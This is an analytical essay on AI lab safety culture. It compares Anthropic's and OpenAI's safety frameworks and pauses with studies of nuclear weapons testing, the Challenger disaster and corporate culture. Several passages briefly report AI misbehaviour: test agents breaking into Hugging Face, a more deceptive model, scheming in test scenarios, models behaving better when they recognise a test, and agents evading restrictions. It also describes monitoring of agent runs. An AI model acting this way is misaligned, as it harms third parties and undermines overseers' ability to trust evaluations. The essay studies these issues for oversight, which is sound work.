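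AI frameworks cover several dangers of this sort. In the scoring of 12 companies' frameworks, measures against losing control of a model were the weakest area of risk treatment, with a median score of 6%. Anthropic had left the safeguards for its higher danger levels largely undefined. It cited a report in which the research organization RAND called the strongest standard of security against theft "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit. Clarke's work gives some reason to prefer admitting a gap to presenting a confident plan that won't work.

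The legal scholar and sociologist Lauren Edelman studied what happens when such structures become part of the law. American civil rights laws banned discrimination at work without specifying what employers had to do about it. Employers wrote policies and set up complaint procedures and equal opportunity offices. Edelman and her colleagues analyzed about a thousand federal court decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly accepted these structures as signs of compliance, often without asking whether they worked, so employers had helped define the law they were supposed to obey. Edelman called these structures symbolic but did not think they were always empty, because some of the people who ran them pushed for real changes.

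Similarly, labs invented AI safety frameworks, and California, New York and the European Union then began to require them. Anthropic counts this among its policy's successes, and it is one, because a company can't quietly drop a document that the law requires. Edelman's research gives reason to watch whether regulators and judges come to treat having a framework as proof that a company is careful.

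### Safety work and the safety of work

In *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019), the Australian safety researchers Rae and Provan argue that organizations need some of this activity even when it prevents no harm. They distinguish safety work, meaning activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, from the prevention of injury. They divide safety work into four kinds, which the table applies to a lab.

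| Kind of safety work | What it is for | Examples in an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Expressing that safety matters | All-hands talks, culture interviews |
| Demonstrated | Showing outsiders that the organization is safe | Safety frameworks, model reports |
| Administrative | Setting internal rules and getting people to follow them | Required evaluations, staff training, release sign-offs |
| Physical | Changing the work or its surroundings | Limits on who can use a model or copy its weights, isolated test environments, training a model to refuse dangerous requests |

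In a factory, physical safety includes a guard on a machine. The nearest equivalent in a lab is anything that changes what a model or its users can do. Training therefore appears twice in the table, because a security course for employees counts as administrative safety, while training that changes a model's behavior counts as physical safety.

Evaluations are harder to classify. They are administrative when an internal rule requires them, and their results become demonstrated safety when the lab publishes them in a model report. They make a physical difference only if someone changes the model or its release conditions because of the results. An evaluation can also cause harm itself. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

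Rae and Provan argue that safety work grows because safety is extremely difficult to measure, so evidence of safety work takes its place. For example, it is easy to count an organization's safety frameworks but impossible to count the disasters they have prevented. They add that safety work may help an organization make sense of an uncertain situation, and that without it the organization could not convince others that it was doing enough, and so could not pursue its core business.

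This explanation fits AI labs well. If regulators and customers would stop a lab that failed to convince them, then safety work that convinces them without reducing the danger removes a check on the lab. A lab can therefore need safety work that doesn't benefit the public. Rae and Provan offer a model rather than a measurement, so we can't use it to determine how much of any lab's safety work convinces outsiders without reducing the danger.

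### What 12 companies put in writing

The December 2025 scoring of frameworks is the most detailed check on demonstrated safety so far. Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI drew 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. The researchers gave lower marks for phrases like "we may consider" than for firm commitments.

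Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its rivals' best passage on every point would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

The companies did best at describing how they would make decisions. Ten of the 12 scored at least 50% for their procedures for approving or stopping a model. They did much worse at saying who could challenge those decisions. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, and 8 of the 12 had no executive even partly responsible for risk. Most also got very low marks for risk culture. Four companies shared the highest score, 50%, for stopping development when safeguards are inadequate. One of them, xAI, said only that it "may" shut a system down temporarily.

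The researchers acknowledge that the overall scores, like the marks for risk culture, depend on wording and are weak evidence of what happens inside the companies. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Another group's ranking, which used broader evidence, gave Meta 5%, compared with 21% in this one.

They concluded that frameworks may currently be more useful for developing a company's own risk management than for holding it to account. Meyer and Rowan would predict nearly the reverse, that the documents would be more useful to outsiders than to insiders. But they based this conclusion on reading the documents and did not observe whether employees used them.

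### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy, and most of them have changed what the company is committed to do.

| Version | Date | Main changes to Anthropic's commitments |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause training if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Keep the basic commitment, but with less specific tests and safeguards, and up to six months between full assessments instead of three |
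| 2.1 | March 2025 | No longer define the tests for the next danger level in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Stop requiring the stricter security standard to cover sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Replace the general commitment to pause with narrower ones; publish regular risk reports and a list of safety goals |
| 3.1 to 3.3 | April and May 2026 | Say that the company may also consider pausing in other cases; let the trust order outside reviews |
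| 3.4 | July 2026 | Give unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff |

The original wording was a little indirect, but its meaning was clear enough. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as saying that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work could not keep up. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still opened by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

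Anthropic gave three reasons for dropping it. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so they did little to persuade governments and other companies to act. Politics had turned against regulation. And one company acting alone might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels. In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition." The underlying argument in the current policy is that if careful developers pause and careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the world may be less safe.

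The argument could be correct, but competition was easy to foresee in 2023, and the original promise was valuable mainly because it would hold when rivals were close behind. A pause is also one of the few safeguards a company can carry out alone. Although Anthropic can't secure its models against the best intelligence agencies by itself, it can decline to train them until somebody knows how.

The current policy still contains two firm commitments to delay, but only for models that could largely automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it either has a strong argument that the model is safe or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. If a rival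 is close behind with weaker safeguards, which is more likely, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. In Bromley and Powell's terms, though, Anthropic rewrote the policy before its practice could diverge from it. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others go ahead, had not yet arisen. Rewriting the policy in advance avoids a broken promise on paper, and a company that does so every time will always be in compliance.

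There is also evidence that the policy changed the work. Anthropic says it developed its filters that block questions about chemical and biological weapons to meet the policy's standard, and it turned them on in May 2025. It calls the policy an "internal forcing function", meaning that teams finished safeguards sooner because a model couldn't launch without them. This is the company's own account, but the filters exist and outsiders have tested them. The filters count as physical safety in Rae and Provan's classification, even though the policy that led to them was written partly for demonstration.

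The looser goals that replaced some of the commitments can have effects too. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal for the company to find ways around its own weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to do so. The deadline was January 2027, and the company reported meeting the goal in October 2026. It judged the result itself, and it had chosen a goal that it was moderately confident of reaching and that was easier to meet than a promise to stop training would have been.

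### The pledge at the Nasdaq

In November 2026 Anthropic was also trying to convince investors that it took safety seriously. Before the share sale, Amodei told the head of JPMorgan Chase, one of the banks managing it, that the company was "very paranoid" about safety, according to AFP's *Anthropic CEO sells investors on safety, 'no jerks' culture* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026) reports that on November 19, as trading began, he said Anthropic would take the time it needed to make its systems safe and would not bend to business or political pressure. Huxiu's *Anthropic伪人公司* (2026), a Chinese profile of the founders, describes him looking down to read the pledge from a sheet of paper.

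Few corporate promises have had as many witnesses as Amodei's, and Rappaport would have counted it as a public acceptance of a rule. But it would be very hard to catch him breaking it, since nobody outside the company can tell whether business pressure influenced a launch date. Nine months earlier, his company had named competition as a reason for weakening its policy. The pledge rules out little, because the company could reply that it was adapting to competition and not bending to it.

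In an interview the same day, he was slightly more specific. He compared AI progress to a car that can suddenly go 200 miles per hour, and suggested driving at 90 while working out how to do so safely (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*).

Eleven days later, Anthropic announced the six-week delay described earlier. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had pushed back the model's training, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general release. The difference matters because, as with Mythos, delaying only the release need not slow the company's own research. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so investors' reaction did not make the delay a costly signal.

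The staff reassignments are better evidence that something changed. Amodei said Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. A company that wanted only to impress investors could have announced the delay and left those people where they were. It would be worth checking in a year how many of them are still doing safety work.

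### OpenAI's disbanded teams

A company can set up a team for outsiders to see, much as it can publish a document for them. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the team, over four years, a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team until both left OpenAI in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

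*AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that Leike complained as he left OpenAI that "safety culture and processes" had come second to products, which OpenAI disputed. He also said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. People familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received the share it was promised. If they were right, OpenAI's practice did not match its policy. Announcing the promise had required little of OpenAI and won it attention and recruits, and outsiders could not check how much computing power the team was getting.

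OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for powerful AI, in October 2024. It had created a Mission Alignment team the month before, and it disbanded that team in early 2026.

Closing a team doesn't necessarily end its work, though closing three in less than two years looks bad. At Silbey's university, the chemists handled safety themselves and did not want an outsider to do it. OpenAI could similarly argue that safety researchers have more influence when they work alongside the people who train the models. A separate team can also keep safety away from everyone else. It would help to know whether the researchers who moved could still get computing power and delay a launch, which an organization chart doesn't show.

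### What OpenAI paused in August 2026

The best evidence that a safety framework can interrupt a lab's work also comes from OpenAI. Voss writes that the company paused its largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward, because its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level under its Preparedness Framework. In its own posts, OpenAI confirms that it paused training but gives a more complicated reason.

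OpenAI announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

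Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI was still holding its largest planned run while it gathered more evidence that the models behaved as intended. It cited Astra's abilities and the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra, as reasons for urgency, and said that its new approach went beyond the existing framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, connected the two-week pause to the break-in and said that the company had restarted the large run on August 28.

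The framework clearly led OpenAI to restrict work on Astra, but the two-week pause resulted at least as much from an accident, and the hold on the largest run came from new requirements that OpenAI was still writing. According to Fortune (2026), the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically," which is hard to reconcile with its later account.

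OpenAI also applied the framework fairly leniently. Its commitment, as quoted in the scoring of frameworks, was to "halt further development" at the Critical level, but it halted only some development and let work continue wherever it met the new requirements. That reading is defensible, since the purpose of halting is to get safeguards in place, but someone who had read only the commitment would have expected a fuller halt.

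OpenAI says the work itself did change. The company cut riskier tasks off from the internet and began monitoring all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools; its earlier monitoring had not covered all of these runs. The new monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Fortune reports that OpenAI had never before paused any of its AI development over safety.

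The framework was never meant to prevent the release of a Critical model for good, though a skeptic could object that OpenAI still released Astra, its first model at that level, in September and decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. It is more worrying that some of the strongest measures came after a break-in at another company, and the posts don't show how much OpenAI would have paused if the tests on Astra had been the only warning.

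### When people start to enforce a ceremonial document

OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, and for more than two and a half years none of its models reached the Critical level. During that time the commitment required no sacrifice, and nobody could have told from the text whether the company would honor it. In August 2026, people inside the company already had a definition of the danger and a promised response, both written before anyone knew which model they would delay. Without these, they would have had to argue about whether to slow down at all.

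The sociologist Tim Hallett observed a similar change at an American elementary school and described it in a 2010 article. Officially, teachers were accountable for how they taught, but for years administrators had left them alone in their classrooms. Then a new principal began to enforce the existing policy by visiting classrooms and checking teachers' work, and the teachers reacted with confusion and anger.

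In a lab, the enforcers could be employees. Under Anthropic's current policy, staff can report violations anonymously and choose who receives the report. The company must investigate, protect those who report from retaliation, and update the board regularly. At least 200 employees see the full risk reports and could challenge a misleading public version. None of this helps if the policy is too vague to violate, and fewer people see the full reports now than before July.

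Courts and regulators could also enforce such documents. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. For a company worth over a trillion dollars, the lawsuit and the publicity might matter more than the fine. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so its more ambitious promises may be harder to enforce in court.

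Critics cannot punish a company, but they can quote its own words against it. Nathan Calvin used the February revision against Anthropic in October, and Amodei had to defend the revision in public. Calvin could do this because Anthropic keeps its old versions online with a record of the changes. The study that scored the frameworks found that some other companies had weakened their commitments without any clear explanation, which makes such criticism much harder.

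All of these people depend on the text staying the same long enough for them to use it. Anthropic's chief executive and the official in charge of the policy can propose a change, which the board approves after consulting the trust, and the company may publish the new version on the day it takes effect. It revised the policy this way five times between February and July 2026. An evaluator who cites the policy to object to a release could find a week later that the passage has changed, although the company would have to publish the changes.

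## How repeated tests and reviews make danger acceptable

A standard can also loosen while its wording stays the same, if people test and discuss a danger so often without harm that it stops worrying them. The best-known accounts of this are Gusterson's study of nuclear weapons designers and the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger. The weapons designers and the shuttle engineers both tested and reviewed their work seriously, and much of their confidence came from those tests and reviews. AI labs that evaluate every model before release could become confident in the same way.

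### Living among bomb designers

Gusterson arrived in Livermore, California, in 1987, after his professors let him drop a plan to do fieldwork in Africa. The town had one of the two American laboratories that designed nuclear weapons. According to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), he had been a peace activist and was surprised by how much he liked a Livermore scientist he debated. He expected a cold welcome as an Englishman studying a secret military site, but people accepted him. In a 2008 interview, he told the antinuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott that he had lived in three houses with people from the laboratory, gone to a different church each week, and joined the laboratory's singles' group and its basketball and baseball teams.

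Gusterson could not join the secret work, so his book rests on interviews rather than participant observation, as the Danny Reviews piece on *Nuclear Rites* points out. He knew the designers' social lives at first hand but their tests mostly from what they told him. People's memories of their own work can be too tidy, as Spencer's were at the Salk Institute.

Many of the scientists were Democrats, though he had expected to meet Reagan conservatives. Some had protested against the Vietnam War, and about three-quarters of those he interviewed were active Christians. Most were sure that their weapons prevented war and that nobody would ever use them. One said he could never work on conventional weapons because it would be immoral. MIT News reported that some Christians at the laboratory suffered when local churches attacked it in the 1980s.

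The designers' daily habits kept their attention off the weapons' potential victims. They called a bomb a "device", and most mentioned its effects on people only in passing. Secrecy rules stopped them from discussing their projects at home, where someone might have questioned the work. One wife first learned what her husband worked on by sitting in on his interview with Gusterson.

Gusterson compared three scientists who had seen bombs explode above ground. The first called the result spectacular. The second found it stunning, but it left him with a "very heavy feeling" and lasting doubts. The third crouched in terror and wet himself, and he eventually stopped working on such weapons. By the 1980s all tests took place underground, so younger designers never had an experience like his.

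### What a nuclear test established

Designers competed to get their ideas onto the test schedule. A designer whose idea was chosen might work 70 or 80 hours a week in the last few weeks before the test, sometimes sleeping in the office. In Nevada, the team lowered the device into a deep hole, along with instruments to measure the explosion in the tiny fraction of a second before it vaporized them. Workers filled in the hole, and everyone retreated to a control room to watch needles flicker. A few hours later the ground usually collapsed into a crater. By the late 1980s a test could cost $50 million, and there were about 18 a year.

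The tests had an obvious technical purpose. They showed whether a smaller or lighter design, or one with less plutonium, exploded as its designer had predicted, and they settled the final version before another site manufactured it.

Gusterson argues that nuclear tests were also rites of passage. Newcomers worked as apprentices until they got a test of their own, and the results helped determine whose judgment counted. His essay *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*, published by the Institute for Advanced Study, says that "people were tested as much as weapons." Teams bonded under the pressure and felt let down afterward. Each success also strengthened the designers' belief that competent people could control nuclear weapons, and they extended that belief from the device to the politics around it. Gusterson called a test a "symbolic simulation" of deterrence.

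A designer who predicts the size of an explosion, confirms it with instruments, and does the same the next year has good reason to be confident in the device, even without an apprenticeship or late nights. But the designers were also confident that governments would refrain from using the weapon, which no test instrument could measure. Ritual may explain how their confidence spread so far. They could also have picked up the belief from military strategists, or from the fact that nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Interviewing the same designers before and after their first test would have helped to settle the question.

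In the late 1980s the laboratory insisted that it could not guarantee aging nuclear weapons without tests, and only one of its scientists, Ray Kidder, disagreed in public. The United States stopped testing in 1992. The following year a laboratory director conceded that the weapons could stay reliable if funding continued. The program that replaced testing started at $4.5 billion a year and paid for giant lasers and supercomputers. Within a decade the laboratory had reversed its position and found new ways to train designers and rank their judgment.

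This fits Gusterson's theory, but it also fits a more ordinary explanation, that new experiments replaced some of the lost evidence and the funding persuaded people. A retired designer told Gusterson that an inexperienced colleague with a simulation is like a drunk driver, wrongly convinced of having excellent judgment. The designer had valued tests because they could embarrass people. A rite is a much better safeguard when it can embarrass its participants than when it always ends in congratulations.

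### One warning sign through four years of reviews

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the designers had not expected hot gas to touch either ring. A 1977 test showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure when it should have closed. An engineer at NASA's Marshall center wrote that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable", but the manufacturer, Thiokol, did not think the problem was serious.

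Before each launch, NASA held a Flight Readiness Review, a series of up to five briefings at Marshall followed by one at headquarters. The Presidential Commission went through the briefing charts to find out what presenters had said about the O-rings.

| Review | What had happened to the O-rings | How presenters described it |
|---|---|---|
| March 1982 | Gas had burned 0.053 inches into a ring | Did not mention it |
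| March 1984 | Erosion in two joints | "Acceptable" |
| September 1984 | Erosion in two joints, and soot behind a main ring for the first time | "Allowable" |
| February 1985 | The worst leakage so far, after the coldest launch | "Acceptable risk" |
| July 1985 | A main ring had failed to seal and its backup had eroded | "Closed" |
| September 1985 | Erosion in two places | "Within experience base" |
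| December 1985 | Erosion in two joints | "No 61-B flight anomalies" |
| January 1986 | Damage in three joints | "No 61-C Flight Anomalies" |

The engineers' judgment in 1984 that erosion was acceptable was based on a calculation and a laboratory test. Thiokol had calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and in the test a ring missing 0.095 inches still sealed at three times the pressure in the motor. The margin was only about 5%, but reviewers had a number to compare with each flight's damage.

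In April 1985 a ring lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the calculated maximum. NASA said the calculation assumed a ring that sealed, and this one never had. The leak check before launch could miss a bad ring at low pressure because putty in the joint blocked the air. NASA therefore raised the test pressure for that type of joint, as it already had for the others. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters, that the result should have made him doubt the calculation for every joint.

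The stronger leak check also blew holes in the putty, and hot gas came through them and burned the rings. As NASA raised the pressure in the joints near the nozzle, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Witnesses from NASA and Thiokol said they had known the check could do this. They accepted it because they wanted to be sure each ring could seal.

Other evidence did not reach senior managers. In February 1985 Thiokol told managers at Marshall that cold weather made leaks more likely. By the time the analysis reached headquarters, it had shrunk from 18 pages to one chart that did not mention temperature. That July, Mulloy put a formal constraint on launches because of the O-rings, then waived it for each of the next six flights. Headquarters did not know about the constraint. On the morning Challenger launched, the joint was at 31°F, 22 degrees colder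 than on any earlier flight.

### Why the reviews didn't stop it

Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Commission, called NASA's decisions "a kind of Russian roulette" in which each safe flight became a reason to lower the standard. The Commission mostly blamed managers for poor decisions and communication.

Vaughan disagreed, concluding that "no one was playing 'Russian roulette'" (quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). Engineers analyzed the damage after each flight, and the analysis and the flights that followed convinced them that it was safe to continue. She called this the normalization of deviance in her 1996 book on the launch. *Risk in the rules*, in Times Higher Education, reports that she spent years reading the review documents before she interviewed anyone, because she thought the disaster would distort people's memories.

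As Vaughan explains in *System Effects*, the warnings looked much less clear at the time than in hindsight. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage might be followed by one with none. Others seemed weak, because the conditions were so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. Eventually erosion was so common that it seemed to show the machine was working as predicted. Many other shuttle parts also had problems on every mission, and NASA did stop flights for those it considered a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct.

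The review was formal and adversarial, but the people at the top depended on the booster team for their data. The team's conclusion that the joint was safe gained authority as it passed through each level, and the team then used it as the starting point for the next flight. Vaughan writes that the review "ratified" the pattern. Because NASA's staff had followed the rules, they were convinced they had done everything possible for safety.

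The Commission's record mostly supports Vaughan, but staff did not report the launch constraint upward as the rules required. In December 1985 Brian Russell of Thiokol asked his company's project director to have the O-ring problem marked as closed, although he was on a task force that was still trying to solve it. The director passed the request on to NASA four days later. When the Commission asked Russell why he had wanted the problem closed, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." The engineer Roger Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 of a "catastrophe of the highest order". Vaughan's theory explains why distant managers felt safe better than it explains why frightened engineers lost the argument.

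NASA then changed its reviews, for instance by letting engineers attend them at every level. In 2003 it lost the shuttle Columbia after a piece of insulating foam hit the wing. Foam had damaged the shuttle since its first flight, and NASA had always treated this as a maintenance problem. Vaughan, who worked on the investigation, found the same pattern as before. Disturbingly, though, she found no worried memos about the foam like the ones engineers had written about the O-rings.

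### Telling learning from habituation

Livermore's designers and NASA's engineers both gave the danger a technical name, measured it, and discussed the measurements in a set form with colleagues who did the same. Any competent organization has to do this, because people can't fix a problem they are too frightened to examine. But it also makes the danger familiar, and people tend to fear familiar things less even when they control them no better.

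People are learning about a danger if their explanation of it could turn out to be wrong and they change course when it does, and they are becoming habituated if every result leads to the same decision. By that standard, Thiokol's engineers were learning in 1985, although the launch decisions did not change. When they squeezed O-rings and released them at different temperatures, a ring at 100°F kept its contact with the metal, while one at 50°F had not recovered after ten minutes.

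It also matters what each result is compared with. NASA originally required that no gas reach the rings. By late 1985, "within experience base" meant that the damage was no worse than before, so each flight with damage made the next one easier to approve.

A run of good outcomes is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If one shuttle launch in 25 ends in disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (24/25)^24, or about 38%, so NASA's record before Challenger could not rule out a risk that high. Comparing joint damage across flights was more informative. For the type of joint that failed, the Commission counted damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. The night before the launch, managers looked only at the flights with damage, among which no link to temperature was visible.

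### AI evaluations as rites of confidence

NASA engineers could examine a burned ring, but AI safety researchers often have to start by showing that a danger could exist at all. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for a sociology conference in August 2026, analyzes how these researchers' experiments make speculative risks tangible through what it calls behavioral signatures, microcosms, existence proofs and stress tests. An existence proof might be one model that deceives its developers in one setting, and a microcosm might be an invented company where a model has a chance to misbehave. The paper treats the field's ambiguity as productive rather than deceptive, because the ambiguity lets universities, companies, nonprofits and governments work together.

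Making a risk tangible usually makes people more worried at first. But once researchers have a test for deception, a lab can run it on every model, and by the tenth model the result may be a percentage listed beside last year's. An evaluator presents it, someone asks about the sample size, and the group moves on to the next topic. If the release goes well, everyone has a little more reason to trust the procedure. New evaluators may also earn their standing the way designers did at Livermore, by taking charge of a test and defending the results to senior colleagues.

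Gusterson's work suggests watching for confidence that extends beyond what the test measured. An evaluation can show that a team is good at predicting how a model will score. It provides much less evidence about what the model will do when millions of people give it tools and unfamiliar tasks. A team that has predicted ten scores correctly may still feel sure about both.

The public record doesn't show that labs have become habituated in this way, and some of it suggests the opposite. Anthropic added safeguards once it could no longer show with its quick biological tests that the risk was low. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was more deceptive than earlier models. Comparison with earlier models worked there because the change was large enough to notice, but it would work badly for a slow decline. If a lab accepts each new model as long as it deceives people no more than 10%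 more often than the last, ten releases could multiply the rate by 2.6 without anyone approving a large increase.

A fixed limit would prevent that if the people who set it couldn't easily lift it. Safety frameworks contain such limits, but the company that writes the framework usually decides when it has met the limits, much as Mulloy both imposed and waived his launch constraint.

### What past disasters suggest for labs

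Kroll and colleagues draw six lessons from industrial disasters that they think AI developers have not learned. Organizations underestimate risk, reward people for the wrong things, constantly rush and discourage bad news. They also assume that safe parts make a safe system, and they push responsibility onto its operators. Kroll and colleagues argue that AI developers treat good benchmark scores as safety itself. Harm depends on how people and other software use a model, which a benchmark score does not describe.

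Silicon Valley Bank's risk staff ran a test showing that rising interest rates could badly damage its bond holdings. They responded by changing the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and a run by its depositors destroyed it. An AI lab could do the same by rewriting an evaluation that a model has just failed. Sometimes that would be right, because evaluations do have faults, but the lab should worry if it finds faults only in the tests its models fail.

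As a remedy, Kroll and colleagues point to how large technology companies keep their websites running. Engineers and managers agree in advance on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate over a period. If a service exceeds it, delaying new features becomes acceptable despite the drawbacks. Leaders can often override the rule, but doing so is deliberately burdensome, and they have to write up what happened. By comparison, issuing waivers placed almost no burden on Mulloy.

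Error budgets work partly because everyone notices an outage quickly and the company loses money. A lab can't set an error budget for catastrophes, but it could set one for near misses, such as an agent getting around its restrictions during internal use. Staff would then have a reason to report fewer near misses.

The six lessons are more useful as a list of things to look for than as a way to predict accidents, because Kroll and colleagues chose cases that ended badly, and plenty of companies rush for years without a disaster. The researchers also decline to discuss risk "from AI" itself, because they think attention to hypothetical future systems distracts from how real ones fail. Risk from AI itself was already hard to separate from risk from companies' decisions in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Both the agents' actions and OpenAI's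 decisions about internet access and monitoring caused the break-in.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Every shuttle flight used much the same joint, so NASA could build up four years of data on a single fault. A lab may replace its best model within months, and the next one may have different faults. Staff then have less time to get used to any one fault, but they also have no long record to learn from. The review does carry over from one model to the next, so staff may get used to the procedure and trust it with a model whose faults are unlike any it has caught before. Boeing made a related mistake with the 737 MAX. Kroll and colleagues report that the company told regulators a subsystem was safe because it had performed well in a military tanker, although the airliner's version differed in important ways.

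People at NASA also agreed that a leak in the joint could destroy the shuttle, though they argued about how likely a leak was. In AI, experts disagree about whether a model that schemes in a fictional office reveals a real danger or only shows that it can follow a story. A reviewer who dismisses such a result may be normalizing a warning sign or may be right, and often no accident occurs to show which. Models, unlike O-rings, can also behave better when they recognize a test.

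NASA recovered its boosters from the sea after nearly every flight and measured the damage to a thousandth of an inch. AI labs seldom get such clear evidence of how close they came to failure. The Commission and Vaughan could trace the word "acceptable" from one review to the next because NASA had kept its charts. According to Kroll and colleagues, software teams tend to record their decisions in scattered documents, if at all. A lab could easily save the slides from every release review, and an evaluator could then check whether a result that passes today would have blocked a model's release two years ago.

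## What jokes, silence, objections and resignations reveal

Slides from a release review would show what people presented, but not the joke someone made on the way in or the doubt a junior evaluator kept to herself. People rarely mention a norm while everyone is following it, and it is much easier to see when someone breaks it and others react. In the 1960s the sociologist Harold Garfinkel asked his students to behave at home like lodgers, speaking formally and only when spoken to. Their families were bewildered or angry, and some asked whether the students were ill. These reactions showed how familiar the families expected the students to be, though nobody had ever stated this as a rule.

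A fieldworker can't stage an experiment like that around a dangerous model. But employees break expectations on their own when they joke, contradict a colleague, sign letters or resign. Sometimes they turn out to have broken a different norm from the one an outsider would have guessed.

### Complying with irony

*Engineering Culture* (Kunda, 2006) describes the engineering division of a successful American high-tech company that Kunda calls "Tech". The book first appeared in 1992 and began as his 1987 thesis at MIT's business school. With the company's permission, Kunda spent about a year there, attending meetings and workshops, interviewing people at length and reading what the company wrote about its own culture. He could watch both the managers who promoted the culture and the engineers they were trying to influence.

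Tech had grown from a couple of hundred people to tens of thousands, and its managers wanted the newcomers to believe in hard work, sacrifice and the company. *Engineered Culture and Normative Control*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on the book, lists the managers' methods, including choreographed messages from leaders, trained culture experts and internal publications. The experts ran workshops that taught new engineers what Tech stood for. One manager told Kunda that people should get the religion without knowing how they got it. Kunda calls this normative control. The company tries to shape what employees think and feel so that they push themselves without close supervision.

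The engineers often knew what the managers were doing. They could speak the official language with conviction in a presentation and mock it with colleagues an hour later. Kunda found that they judged one another on how well they did both, and on whether they knew when to stop. The irony let them keep some distance from the company while still working very hard for it. It also suited the managers, because a company that prides itself on openness can treat jokes at its own expense as proof that it is open.

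Kunda's argument is hard to refute because he can interpret both enthusiasm and mockery as signs of control. Other researchers take workplace jokes more at face value. *Installation humor*, an ethnographic study of high-tech engineers, treats joking among peers as a form of resistance. To decide between these views, a researcher would have to find out whether the jokers ever did anything differently.

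Compliance without belief was also less of a problem at Tech than it would be in safety work. Tech mostly wanted effort, and an ironic engineer who stayed until midnight still provided it. A safety evaluator with the same attitude can fill in every field of a release form and still miss an unusual result that the form doesn't cover.

### A nickname for the all-hands talk

Employees jokingly call Amodei's fortnightly talks "Dario Vision Quest", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), which quotes the Washington Post. Joking about this ritual could mean that they find the talks a bit absurd and sit through them as Tech's engineers sat through theirs, or that they feel secure enough to tease the boss.

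Anthropologists have long known that insults can express closeness. In 1940 A. R. Radcliffe-Brown described "joking relationships", in which custom allowed people to mock certain relatives, often their in-laws, in ways that might have started a fight if a stranger had done it. The relatives were not supposed to take offense.

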